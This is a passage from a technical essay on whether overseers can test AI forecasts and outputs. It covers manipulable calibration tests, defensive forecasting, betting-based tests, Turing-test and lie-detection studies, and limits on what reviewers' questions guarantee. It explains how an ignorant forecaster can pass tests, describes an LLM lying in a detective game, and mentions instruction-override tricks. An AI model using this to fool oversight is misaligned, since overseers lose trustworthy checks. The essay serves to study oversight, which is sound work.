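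The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the outcomes. Suppose the opponent moves first and discloses the probabilities he will use. The forecaster can then announce those same probabilities and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, because the test passes true forecasts at least that often. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise. So the forecaster can also move first, using a single randomised method that passes with probability at least 1 − ε against every sequence of outcomes.

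The reviewer can make the test as adaptive as she likes. Every evening she might search the record for the kind of day on which the forecasts have done worst, and watch that kind of day from then on. The forecaster can still pass as long as he knows the rule she follows. Drawing the rule at random from a list he knows doesn't help her, because the same argument then applies to his average chance of passing.

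The theorem does not cover a test that the overseer invents later and the forecaster could not have foreseen. But if the overseer finds that test by searching the record of past forecasts and outcomes, then applies it to the same record, she may reject even a forecaster who announced the true probabilities.

### Defensive forecasting

Sandroni's theorem shows that a suitable forecaster exists but gives no practical way to compute the forecasts. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, give a very simple method for a large class of tests. They treat the tester as a gambler and the forecast p as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the unit is full and nothing otherwise. Each evening, before the forecast, the tester announces how many tickets S(p) she would buy at each price p, where a negative number means selling. After the outcome y, which is 1 or 0, her money changes by

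S(p) × (y − p).

Her bets can depend on the whole record, but S must be continuous in the price, so a tiny change in the price can't cause a jump in the number of tickets. The forecaster looks for a price where S(p) = 0 and announces it. If S is positive at every price, he announces 1, and if it is negative at every price, he announces 0.

Suppose that S(p) = 0.7 − p. At a price of 0.5 she would buy 0.2 tickets, gaining 0.10 if the unit is full and losing 0.10 if it isn't. At 0.9 she would sell 0.2 tickets, gaining 0.18 if it isn't full and losing 0.02 if it is. At 0.7 she would not bet, so the forecaster announces 70 percent. If instead S(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, she would buy at every price, so he announces 100 percent. She then buys 0.4 tickets at a price of 1, breaking even if the unit is full and losing 0.4 if it isn't. Whatever she does, he can announce a forecast that keeps her from making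 money.

The forecaster took the 70 percent from the tester's own bet, so his forecast is only as good as her knowledge of the unit. If she made the number up, the forecast may be worthless, but her test won't reveal this. The method needs only her bet for that evening, and *Predictions as statements and decisions* notes that she doesn't have to disclose her whole strategy in advance.

To be calibrated, the forecaster plays against many bets at once, each of which pays off if he makes errors in one narrow range of forecasts. Vovk and colleagues simplify their sum to

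S(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ) × (yᵢ − pᵢ),

where pᵢ and yᵢ are the earlier forecasts and outcomes, and the weight K is large when pᵢ is close to p and small when it isn't. He therefore looks for a value at which his past errors on similar forecasts cancel. They ran this method on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. During the coin tosses, its forecasts were almost identical to those of a standard rule based on the frequency so far. They fell fairly quickly once the zeros began, and after the switch to ones they rose but hesitated around 50 percent.

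Dawid's counterexample shows why continuity matters. Suppose the tester buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price, and the unit is full exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. She bets at every price and gains at least 0.5 every day. But if the forecaster tosses a coin each evening to choose between 49.9 and 50.1 percent, and the outcome can't depend on the toss, her average gain is only 0.001 a day. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, shows that this works in general, because a little randomness in the forecasts has the same effect as smoothing the bets.

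Perdomo and Recht consider scores that depend on the circumstances, the forecast and the outcome. They show that, for a suitable class of these scores, such forecasts keep the average over the real record close to what it would be if each outcome had been a coin toss weighted by the forecast. The gap shrinks as 1/√T. They call this an online form of outcome indistinguishability, and it is useful to anyone who cares only about those scores. But it describes only the record so far. Extending it to next month requires assuming that next month will resemble the past, which no check on the record can prove.

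Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. If the unit is full every weekday and never at weekends, a forecaster who says 71 percent every evening is calibrated but doesn't help anyone plan Saturday's staffing. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an informed forecaster who exploits the freedom that calibration leaves him to influence someone else's decisions. A tester whose bets also depend on the day of the week would force the forecaster to distinguish weekdays from weekends. He could still satisfy her by correcting his past errors, without knowing why weekends are different.

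### Making the tests harder to pass

An ignorant forecaster has a harder time passing when he is tested alongside a rival. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a cross-calibration test by Feinberg and Stewart, which groups the days by what all the forecasters said. Suppose that on 200 days one forecaster said 70 percent and the other said 40 percent. The unit can't have been full on about 70 percent and also about 40 percent of those days, so at least one forecaster fails. If one of them knows the true probabilities, he will very probably pass, and the other can pass only by agreeing with him nearly all the time. If both are ignorant, the comparison reveals little, because they can both use the same defensive method and make the same forecasts.

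The reviewer could also ask what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, consider tests that use only the outcomes and forecasts so far. They prove that an ignorant forecaster can pass any such test almost as reliably as someone who announces the true probabilities, even if the test has no deadline. The game theorist Eran Shmaya proved a similar result for essentially every test that depends only on the actual forecasts and outcomes.

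Some tests do defeat ignorant forecasters, but they require the forecaster to start with a complete theory that gives a probability for every possible history. The reviewer may then reject the forecaster today partly because of what he would say next week if the unit filled up over the weekend. This resembles oracle access, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has to decide by a fixed date, because the minimax argument also applies to complete theories. Fortnow and Vohra add that nobody could feasibly run the known tests of this kind. Some have no limit on the number of steps, and others rely on the continuum hypothesis or the axiom of choice.

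Their own reply is to limit the forecaster's computing power. Suppose the outcomes, read as a string of ones and zeros, spell out a large number followed by its prime factors. Fortnow and Vohra construct a test that rejects a forecaster only if two things happen:

- The string contains a correct factorisation.
- Once the number had appeared, his forecasts gave the string that followed a probability below ε.

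True probabilities rarely fail this test, because they fail only when an event with true probability below ε occurs. But an ignorant forecaster who passes on every sequence must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε as soon as he sees the number. Anyone could then find the factors by drawing about 1/ε random continuations from his forecasts. Much of cryptography relies on the belief that no efficient procedure can factor large numbers. The test is easy to run, because it only involves multiplying the factors and checking that they are prime. A second test by Fortnow and Vohra would force the ignorant forecaster to solve even harder problems.

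This shows that some quick tests are infeasible to pass without knowledge. The tests people normally use don't have this protection, because hospital bed data don't encode factorisations and a defensive forecaster can find each calibrated forecast with a short numerical search.

### What a winning bet shows

A rejection can be much more informative than a pass. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys a method in which a reviewer bets on the outcomes, and her winnings measure the evidence against the forecasts. She starts with 1 unit of money. Each evening she sees the forecast and bets at the odds it implies, never risking more than she has. If the forecasts are right, every bet is fair, so her expected money tomorrow equals her money today, however she chooses the bet.

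Ville's inequality limits her chance of getting rich by luck. If the forecasts are right, the probability that her money ever reaches C is at most 1/C. To see why, suppose she stops betting as soon as she has 20. All her bets are fair, so her expected money on any later date is still 1. If she has reached 20 by then with probability q, her expected money is at least 20q, so q is at most 5 percent. This limit holds for every date, and therefore for the whole future. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which a gambler making fair bets has at most an even chance of ever doubling her money.

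In the following example, p is the forecast probability that the unit will be full. Each evening the reviewer chooses her own probability q and places a bet that multiplies her money by q/p if the unit is full and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it isn't.

| Day | Forecast | Her probability | Unit full? | Multiplier | Her money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | Yes | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | No | 0.75 | 1.5 |
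| 3 | 30% | 60% | Yes | 2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | No | 1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 40% | Yes | 4 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 25% | 50% | Yes | 2 | 24.0 |

The first bet is fair because 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, and the others are fair in the same way. After two full days out of three, she might suspect that the program's low forecasts are too low, so she doesn't bet on the 50 percent forecast on day 4 and bets heavily against the 10 percent forecast on day 5. On day 6 her total passes 20, and she can reject the forecasts at the 5 percent level. She didn't need to decide in advance what to bet or when to stop. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, but Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 percent admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

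The reviewer must place each bet before she sees the outcome, and she must have no relevant information that the program lacks. If she hears about a motorway crash before the program does, she can make money against forecasts that are as good as its information allows. She has then found that the program lacks information, which may be worth knowing, but she hasn't shown that it misuses the information it has.

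Several reviewers can combine their results by averaging their money, because Ville's inequality applies to the average as if it belonged to a single bettor. They can't just report whoever did best, because if 20 reviewers start with 1 unit each, the chance that at least one reaches 20 units by luck can be as high as 100 percent.

Failing to win shows much less than winning does. Suppose the program always forecasts 20 percent and the true rate is 40 percent. A reviewer who bets on 40 percent will typically multiply her starting money by 20 in about a month. If the true rate is 25 percent and she bets on 25 percent, this takes over a year. If she bets on 40 percent instead, she gradually loses her money, even though she is right that the forecasts are too low. A defensive forecaster who can anticipate her bets may also prevent her from ever winning.

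The threshold of 20 is often stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower it if the reviewer commits to a last day. She can still stop earlier, but if she continues past that day, the chance of a false alarm may exceed 5 percent.

### Logical induction

The same idea applies to forecasts about mathematics, where the outcome is a proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities daily as a slow process proves theorems. Each probability is the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true. The tests are traders, efficient procedures that buy and sell in response to all the prices so far, including today's. A trader exploits the market if, under the truth values that the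 theorems proved so far still allow, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

The construction resembles defensive forecasting. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Each trader's trades must vary continuously with prices. Without this rule, if a sentence were true exactly when its own price was below 50 cents, a trader could buy it below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, profiting at every price as the tester did in Dawid's example.

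The guarantee covers every efficient trader, however it adapts, but only in the limit. The bounds in the proof allow the 20th trader on the list, with a budget of 1 dollar, to win up to about 6 million dollars in total. A reviewer using that trader's strategy could find many faults before the guarantee ruled out any more. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the algorithm impractical. A logical inductor eventually keeps the price of every provable sentence above 99 cents, but they also prove that if its theory can describe computer programs, no procedure can calculate, for every such sentence, a day by which this will have happened.

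## Do people detect more when they can ask follow-up questions?

Theorems about questioning describe what an ideal questioner could learn, but how much real people gain from follow-ups has to be measured. Most of the direct evidence comes from Turing tests, in which an interrogator talks with a witness who may be a person or a machine. Researchers can save these conversations and ask other people to judge the transcripts. These readers see everything both sides wrote but had no say in the questions.

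### Interrogators and readers

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) sampled 500 transcripts from more than 6,000 Turing tests run the year before. Half of the witnesses were people, and the rest were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In what the researchers call a displaced Turing test, 109 undergraduates each read 50 transcripts, so each transcript received about 11 verdicts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also read all 500 transcripts in an inverted test, where a machine is the judge.

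The original interrogators were right 64.8 percent of the time, the human readers 48.6 percent, GPT-4 36.4 percent and GPT-3.5 31.4 percent. The readers recognised ELIZA 85 percent of the time, so they were not simply guessing. They had the most trouble with the most convincing GPT-4 witness, which they judged to be human 78 percent of the time, while the interrogators did so 51 percent of the time. The readers judged real people to be human only 58.2 percent of the time.

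GPT-4 did better, at 58 percent, when it read 50 transcripts in a row and could see its earlier verdicts. The paper says this matches the human readers' accuracy of 58.2 percent, but according to its results, that figure is the share of real people whom the readers recognised as human.

The 16-point gap between interrogators and readers has several possible causes. The interrogators came to the study through social media, while the readers were students earning course credit. Interrogators could also see how long a witness took to reply. And someone reading 50 conversations in a row may pay less attention than someone taking part in one.

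Even without these differences, the comparison would not measure how much follow-ups help, because the readers benefited from them too. If an interrogator followed up on an odd answer, the transcript included both that answer and the reply. The reader's disadvantage is that he may have a different suspicion that the interrogator's questions didn't settle.

In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the experiment with interrogators and readers from the same group of students. In the live tests, 111 participants held 616 conversations of up to five minutes, and 50 others read 50 transcripts each. The gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

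| Judge | Right about people | Right about machines | Overall | If half the witnesses were people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators | 71% | 60% | 64% | 65.5% |
| Readers | 73% | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 25% | 49% | 58.5% |

The last column, which averages the first two, is a fairer measure of skill than the overall score. The witness was a machine in 395 of the 616 conversations, so a judge who always answered "machine" would also have scored 64 percent overall. GPT-4o did so badly overall because it judged 81 percent of the witnesses to be human.

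This gap isn't statistically significant, but it may still be real. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of roughly 4.6 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 5 points in the readers' favour to 13 points in the interrogators'. The earlier 16-point gap was probably due largely to differences between the populations, as Rathi and colleagues suggest.

These experiments suggest only that, in short chats, students who ask the questions themselves do not do much better than students who read the answers. To measure the value of follow-ups directly, researchers would have to randomly assign some interrogators to write all their questions beforehand and let the others choose as they go, which none of these experiments did.

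### Which questions worked

The models tested in those studies are now old. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators questioned a person and a machine side by side and had to pick the person. Over 1,023 games of up to five minutes each, 284 students and online workers took turns as the interrogator and the person being questioned. When GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent without that persona.

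In a further study with 15-minute games, interrogators had more time for follow-ups and exchanged nearly three times as many messages, but they still picked GPT-5 over the real person 59 percent of the time. Both studies included Llama 3.1 with the same persona. Online workers identified the person playing against it in 35 percent of the short games and 44 percent of the long ones. That improvement may be real, but different people took part in the two studies, and a difference of this size could easily be chance.

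Jones and Bergen also classified what the interrogators asked. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50 percent. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19 percent and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The most accurate interrogators were the few who typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Those who asked about the weather or human experiences were the least accurate. Interrogators chose their own strategies, so people who try strange messages may simply be better judges.

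In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) looked more closely at how judges reach a verdict. In their Finnish-language test, 36 judges sent each question to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, saw both answers, and said which one they thought was human and why. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The judges also gave 178 interim verdicts, one after each question. The score in the table is right verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by all verdicts of that kind, so guessing would give 0.

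| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang and grammar | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known limits and habits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and bodily experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Earlier answers in the conversation | 9 | −0.11 |

Language was the judges' most common opening strategy and also their worst. Sixteen judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they reached 23 verdicts that way, of which two were right and 15 were wrong. Knowledge of language models had a positive score, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

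Only nine verdicts, from six judges, relied on consistency or other information from earlier answers. Segersven and Henttonen classified the reason for each verdict, not the reason for each question, so this count doesn't show how often judges asked follow-ups. A judge might ask a question because of an earlier answer and then base the verdict on a missing comma. Still, the low count suggests that people seldom use what several answers show together, which is where follow-ups should help most.

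On average, each judge used between two and three of the five strategies over about five questions. Classified by strategy, judges vary only moderately, and two strategies account for almost three-quarters of the verdicts. But the categories are very broad, so two judges who both ask about memories may have almost no questions in common.

### Evidence that interrogators overlook

A judge can fail by asking the wrong question or by misreading the answer. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about misreading. Newer models read 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and tried to pick the one in each pair with the human witness. The live interrogators had been right in 54.6 percent of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9 percent and GPT-5.5 in 75.9 percent. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical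 patterns in text, reached 89.4 percent when given only the witnesses' side of the conversations.

None of these judges asked any questions, so the interrogators' questions had drawn out far more evidence than the interrogators used. The newer models may have had an unfair advantage, because their training data could include text from the older models they were judging. Like people, the newer models were also less accurate when witnesses had a persona. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 95.8 to 59 percent, and that of the human interrogators fell from 68.5 to 39.9 percent.

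Models were worse judges than people in 2024 but have since become better, and *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) also shows this reversal. It measures sensitivity, which is a judge's ability to distinguish human and AI witnesses, regardless of any general tendency to answer "human". GPT-4 was less sensitive than human interrogators, and GPT-5 was more sensitive.

Overseers usually care more about whether a system is honest than whether it is human. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game in which the player questions two language models about an incident, knowing that one of them is allowed to lie. The player can ask each model up to four questions, and neither model sees the other's conversation. Players identified the liar in 56.6 percent of 415 completed games in Italian, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

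The deceptive model tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers. A simple rule based on these signs picked it out 75.6 percent of the time. Players used only about four and a half of their eight questions on average, but the rule worked on the answers they did get, so asking too few questions can't fully explain their results.

### Practice and expertise

Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge about language models nor frequency of chatbot use consistently affected accuracy. Students did better than online workers with almost every strategy, perhaps because they shared a campus and its slang with the human witnesses.

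The evidence on whether people improve with practice is mixed. Readers in the 2024 study did, even without learning whether they were right, but readers in the 2025 replication didn't. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) reports the clearest gains, among middle-school pupils who tried to spot AI players in a group game. The odds of a correct identification rose by about 21 percent with each round. Part of that rise may be due to pupils having more evidence later in a game, but on a second day they also needed fewer rounds and used the AI's known limitations more deliberately.

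Even a test in which an AI imitated one specific author has given no clear result so far. In *Who are you?* (2026), interrogators chose the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, the true rate could be anywhere from 43 to 82 percent.

### Questioning human liars

Psychologists have studied the questioning of human liars for much longer. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed several decades of experiments and found that people without special aids or training tell lies from truths about 54 percent of the time. Asking questions does not necessarily improve accuracy. Research on the "probing effect" found that judges tend to believe a speaker more after he has answered probing questions, whether or not he is lying.

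Expert questioning can greatly improve lie detection. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information Rather Than Passive Behavioral Observation* (2014), Timothy Levine and colleagues described two experiments in which students played a trivia game for money and had a chance to cheat. In the first, one expert interviewed 33 of the students and judged all 33 correctly. When 136 other students watched the recordings, they were right 79.1 percent of the time. In the second, five experts conducted 89 interviews and were right 97.8 percent of the time, while 34 students who watched a sample of 36 interviews were right 93.6 percent of the time.

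So people who asked no questions did far better than the usual 54 percent, provided that someone else had asked good ones. As in the Turing tests, anyone who saw the answers could get most of the benefit of questioning. The remaining gap between experts and observers reflects both skill and the freedom to choose questions. All the interviews were about one kind of cheating.

In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Aldert Vrij and colleagues tested whether unexpected questions expose liars. They separately interviewed the members of each pair about a lunch that the two had either eaten together or agreed to pretend they had. The interviewer began with questions that liars would expect, then asked unexpected ones about the layout of the restaurant and the order of events, and had each person draw the room. Liars' answers matched less well than truth-tellers' did, but only on the unexpected questions.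 By comparing those answers, the researchers could classify up to 80 percent of the pairs correctly. The interviewer had planned the questions in advance, so they did not have to be follow-ups to work. They worked because the liars could not predict them, as in Shieber's argument about lookup tables.

### Models that question other models

When the questioner is a language model, researchers can control exactly which earlier answers it receives. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) first gave a target model a fixed set of questions. A second model, the evaluator, then read some of the questions and answers, formed a hypothesis about the target's weaknesses, and wrote a new question to test it. A third model checked these new questions and rejected 40 to 70 percent of them, depending on the subject. The evaluator also received the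 results of its earlier questions.

In one series of tests, Brown and colleagues scored how inconsistent models' forecasts were. If a model gives event A a probability of 50 percent, and gives B 60 percent if A happens, it should give 30 percent to both happening. The score measured how far models departed from this rule. With Llama 3.1 as the evaluator, inconsistency was about twice as high on the adaptive questions as on the fixed set. The choice of evaluator mattered about as much. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.33 on questions written by Llama 3.1 and 0.62 on questions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

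The doubling overstates what the evaluator gained from seeing answers, because the procedure began with the ten examples on which forecasts had been least consistent. It also looks for difficult questions, so the result does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Brown and colleagues' experiment on legal questions comes closer to isolating the value of earlier answers. They gave the evaluator either a random selection of questions or a selection that showed which ones the target had got right and wrong. The evaluator wrote significantly harder questions when it had this information, and seeing the target's written reasoning helped it further. But seeing the reasoning made no difference on questions about common misconceptions.

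Other models, especially weaker ones, also failed many of the new questions, even though the evaluator had not written the questions for them. Part of the gain therefore came from finding questions that are hard for many models, which can then go on a fixed list. The experiments were small, with about 40 questions per evaluation. When 20 people checked 20 of the questions on misconceptions, the majority agreed with the checking model every time, but individual checkers agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time.

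## Can a human questioner be described by a fixed class of tests?

Experiments show which questions people tend to ask, but a guarantee for a class of tests protects the hospital only if the class includes whatever its reviewer will do. Whether any class can include all of that depends on how we describe the reviewer.

### The overseer as a strategy

An overseer's strategy is a rule that gives her next question for every possible partial transcript and her verdict for every complete one. Nobody has to write the rule down. It can account for everything she learns from the answers, because it can give different questions or verdicts for different transcripts. If she sometimes acts on a whim, we can treat her as having picked one of several strategies at random before the session.

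Suppose a questioner asks 20 questions from a menu of 100 and gets a yes or no each time. She may have to choose a question after any of 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, series of earlier answers. With 100 options each time, there are 100^(2^20 − 1) possible strategies. It takes about 7 million bits to specify one, plus another million for the verdict she would reach after each complete series of answers.

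Someone who wanted a guarantee for every strategy might count each as a separate test and apply the union bound. For a margin of 3 points with probability 95 percent, the number of checked cases would then have to be

(ln 40 + 1,048,575 × ln 100) / (2 × 0.03²),

or about 2.7 billion.

Nearly all of these cases are unnecessary. The strategies all draw on the same 100 questions, and about 4,600 cases are enough to answer those accurately, which leaves no inaccurate answer for any strategy to find. The union bound overstates the number of cases needed because it adds up the failure probabilities of all the strategies, although they fail on the same samples.

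She doesn't need a menu if her strategy is fixed independently of the checked cases. A single strategy with 20 yes-or-no answers can reach at most 1,048,575 questions, and about 9,800 cases are enough to make the answers to all of them accurate at once. The hospital doesn't have to know her strategy. Dwork and colleagues describe an analysis as a sequence of algorithms, which they say can represent the analyst's own choices and "need not be explicitly specified". She may also know anything about the hospital's patients in general, as long as anything she learns about which of them are in the sample comes only from the 20 answers.

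The guarantees in earlier sections depend on the size of the questioner's menu of tests, the number of bits of feedback she receives, the number of rounds and her computing power, so the number of possible strategies is the wrong measure.

### A class large enough for any human

The argument for a fixed class is that a person can do only a limited amount of computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, concluded that 10^15 arithmetic operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He thought it unlikely that more than 10^21 are required, but stressed that the science is far from settled.

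At the lower figure, an hour of thought takes 3.6 × 10^18 operations. If each operation counts as one logic gate, the class of tests can be all circuits with that many gates. For any reviewer who spends an hour on a patient's file and outcome and then says yes or no, this class contains a circuit that can substitute for her if the estimate is right, though imitating her exact verdicts might take more computation than performing as well as she does. A program that passes every test in the class also passes hers, whatever she thinks of during the hour.

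But such a program has to predict at least roughly as well as she can. Suppose half of the patients survive, and after studying a file she predicts the outcome correctly 90 percent of the time. The test "her prediction matches the outcome" then outputs yes on 90 percent of real pairs. If the program gives every patient a 50 percent chance of survival, the test outputs yes on only 50 percent of simulated pairs, so the test's advantage is 0.4. To pass at ε = 0.01, the program's simulated outcomes must match her predictions at least 89 percent of the time. So it has to compute her prediction for most patients. Dwork and colleagues begin their hardness proof for outcome indistinguishability in the same way, with a test that computes a function and so forces the program to compute it too.

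With sample access and ε = 0.01, their construction gives a program about 10,000 times as large as the test, so each prediction takes 10,000 times the computation of her hour of thought. Carlsmith puts the Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, and at that speed the prediction for each patient would take about 25 hours. If she may also enter one other file before giving her verdict, the bound is far larger. Even at ε = 0.1, one prediction could take Fugaku over a billion years. Smaller programs may exist for ordinary patients, since the lower bounds concern artificial populations.

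The developers would also need an impossible number of checked cases. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If one bit per synapse were enough to describe a reviewer, the class would have 2^(10^14) members at the low end of that range. Under the rule of about log|A|/ε² cases, the developers would then need about 7 × 10^17 patients for ε = 0.01. Most members of the class would not correspond to any real person, but nobody knows how to pick out the ones that do.

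Tools make it hard to fix a size in advance. An hour on Fugaku gives the reviewer about 400 times as much computation as her own brain, at the lower estimate, so a class sized for her alone doesn't cover what she can do with a computer. Cryptographers avoid this problem by allowing every feasible computation, but their definitions describe what happens as problems grow and don't give a size that a developer could build for.

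#### Describing her beliefs instead

An AI system that surpasses its overseer may more easily anticipate her conclusions. Lang and Forré (2025) rely on this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* to address a related problem, how to infer what a person values from her ratings of an AI's behaviour when she may misjudge what the AI did. They cite an experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a robot hand and sometimes believed that the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball.

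Lang and Forré describe the evaluator by the features she cares about and a fixed function that maps each observation to the features she believes are present. They concede that nobody can specify her features exactly, so they ask only for a model that "covers" her, meaning one that can represent all the values and ratings her true description allows. This resembles asking for a class of tests that includes the evaluator's test, without knowing which one it is. They suggest building the model from a large AI system's internal representations, assuming the system is capable enough for a linear function to recover her concepts from those representations.

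Their evaluator, however, rates observations from a fixed set and cannot ask for another camera angle. If each transcript were treated as an observation, the function would have to specify what the evaluator believes after every one. With 100 possible questions and two possible answers per round, there are about 10^46 transcripts of 20 rounds.

### Questions that nobody listed

People also invent questions. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017), in *Question Asking as Program Generation*, used a data set in which 40 players saw partly uncovered boards from a game similar to Battleship. For each board, a player could type any question that had a one-word answer. The data set contains 605 questions, such as whether two ships touch or whether all the ships are the same size. Rothe and colleagues wrote a small programming language that could express all of them. Even with 36 tiles and three ships,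 the language allows too many questions to list, so they estimated totals over the set by sampling. *Modeling question asking using neural program generation* (2019), which studies a similar game, describes the problem as a search through infinitely many questions.

But the players' questions were rather short. A player who wanted as much information as possible from one answer could ask for the red ship's length plus 10 times the blue ship's plus 100 times the purple ship's, which reveals all three lengths. Rothe and colleagues found that maximising information alone often leads to such questions, while people prefer concise ones.

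This preference makes it possible to cover invented questions without listing them. Bertran and colleagues give a bound for short descriptions and apply it to prompts for AI agents. The same calculation works for questions. If a question has at most 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are at most 100,000^33 possible questions. With 10,000 checked cases, there is a 95 percent probability that the answers to all these questions are within 13.9 percentage points of their true values. With 100,000 cases, the margin falls to 4.4 points.

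Under this guarantee, the reviewer can read every file and take suggestions from anyone, because the bound covers every question she could type. She can't get around it by listing 200 admission numbers, since only a handful fit in 32 tokens. But a procedure chosen in advance, such as one particular version of a grading model, must score each case on each question. If a person who has read the cases interprets the question afterwards, she can adjust its meaning to fit them.

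Bertran and colleagues note that the bound is loose because it gives every string of tokens the same weight. A refinement is to give each question x a probability p(x) beforehand, for instance from a language model that has not seen the checked cases. The margin for question x is then

√((ln(2/β) + ln(1/p(x))) / (2n)),

where β is again the accepted probability of failure. With 10,000 cases, the margin is 3.0 points for a question with a probability of one in a million, and 4.4 points for one with a probability of 2^−50, or about one in 10^15. Ordinary questions get narrow margins and contrived ones get wide margins. For their agents' prompts, Bertran and colleagues leave open how to choose suitable probabilities.

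A question can be answered accurately and still fall outside the developers' guarantee. Suppose the reviewer reads in a medical journal that two drugs are dangerous together and decides to test for the pair. The article contains no information about which patients are in the hospital's sample, so her margin is unaffected. But the developers may have shown only that the program passes tests that use one drug at a time.

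### What carries over between sessions

After her first session, the reviewer knows 20 facts about the checked cases. If she returns to the same cases, these can influence every question she asks. For the purposes of the theorem, two sessions of 20 questions are one session of 40. The number of possible transcripts is multiplied by 2^20 with each session, and with 10,000 cases the margin grows as follows:

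| Sessions of 20 yes-or-no answers | Bits of feedback | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 200 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 400 | 11.9 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 18.7 |

After 50 sessions, the margin is about 19 points, although no session was longer than before. That margin is a worst-case limit, but a majority vote among 999 random rules would still score about 10 points too high on these files.

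The margin grows because information passes from one session to the next. Suppose 50 reviewers hold one session each on the same cases and never exchange information. Each reviewer's questions depend on only 20 answers, so the 50 sessions involve at most 50 × (2^20 − 1) possible questions. The margin that holds for all of these questions at once is 3.3 points. If each reviewer tells the next what she found, the margin is 18.7 points again.

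Language models could serve as isolated reviewers because, as Bertran and colleagues point out, a fresh agent has no memory of an earlier run except what its prompt contains. An organisation loses this isolation if it lets the agents share notes or writes earlier findings into their prompts.

#### Forgetting

Nobody can reset a human reviewer, but she may forget earlier answers. Suppose each of her questions depends only on the last 20 answers, and she doesn't look up her older questions, since they may reveal older answers. Then there are at most 1,000 × 2^20 possible questions over 50 sessions, and the margin is 3.5 points instead of 18.7.

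Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for gradual forgetting. Their parameter λ, between 0 and 1, limits how much of a difference in the questioner's earlier knowledge survives each new answer. The amount of relevant history is on the order of

ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ),

which is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 458 for λ = 0.99. For a fixed λ below 1, the error grows only slowly with the number of questions.

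They also model the opposite habit, anchoring, in which early answers shape her views and later ones matter less and less. If each answer has at most 90 percent of the influence of the one before, the corresponding quantity is about 9.5, however many questions she asks. Anchoring protects the estimates but makes her a worse investigator, because she hardly responds to surprising late evidence.

#### Advice and reading

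Advice from anyone who has seen the checked cases also counts as feedback. If an AI system has read the files and suggests a 32-token question, the suggestion could carry up to about 530 bits, as much as 26 sessions of yes-or-no answers. Most suggestions reveal far less, but the reviewer usually can't tell how much they reveal.

This might not matter if people take in information slowly enough. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) cites a survey by Zheng and Meister, who estimate that information affecting the outcome of human tasks flows at about 10 bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls this figure contested and gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading.

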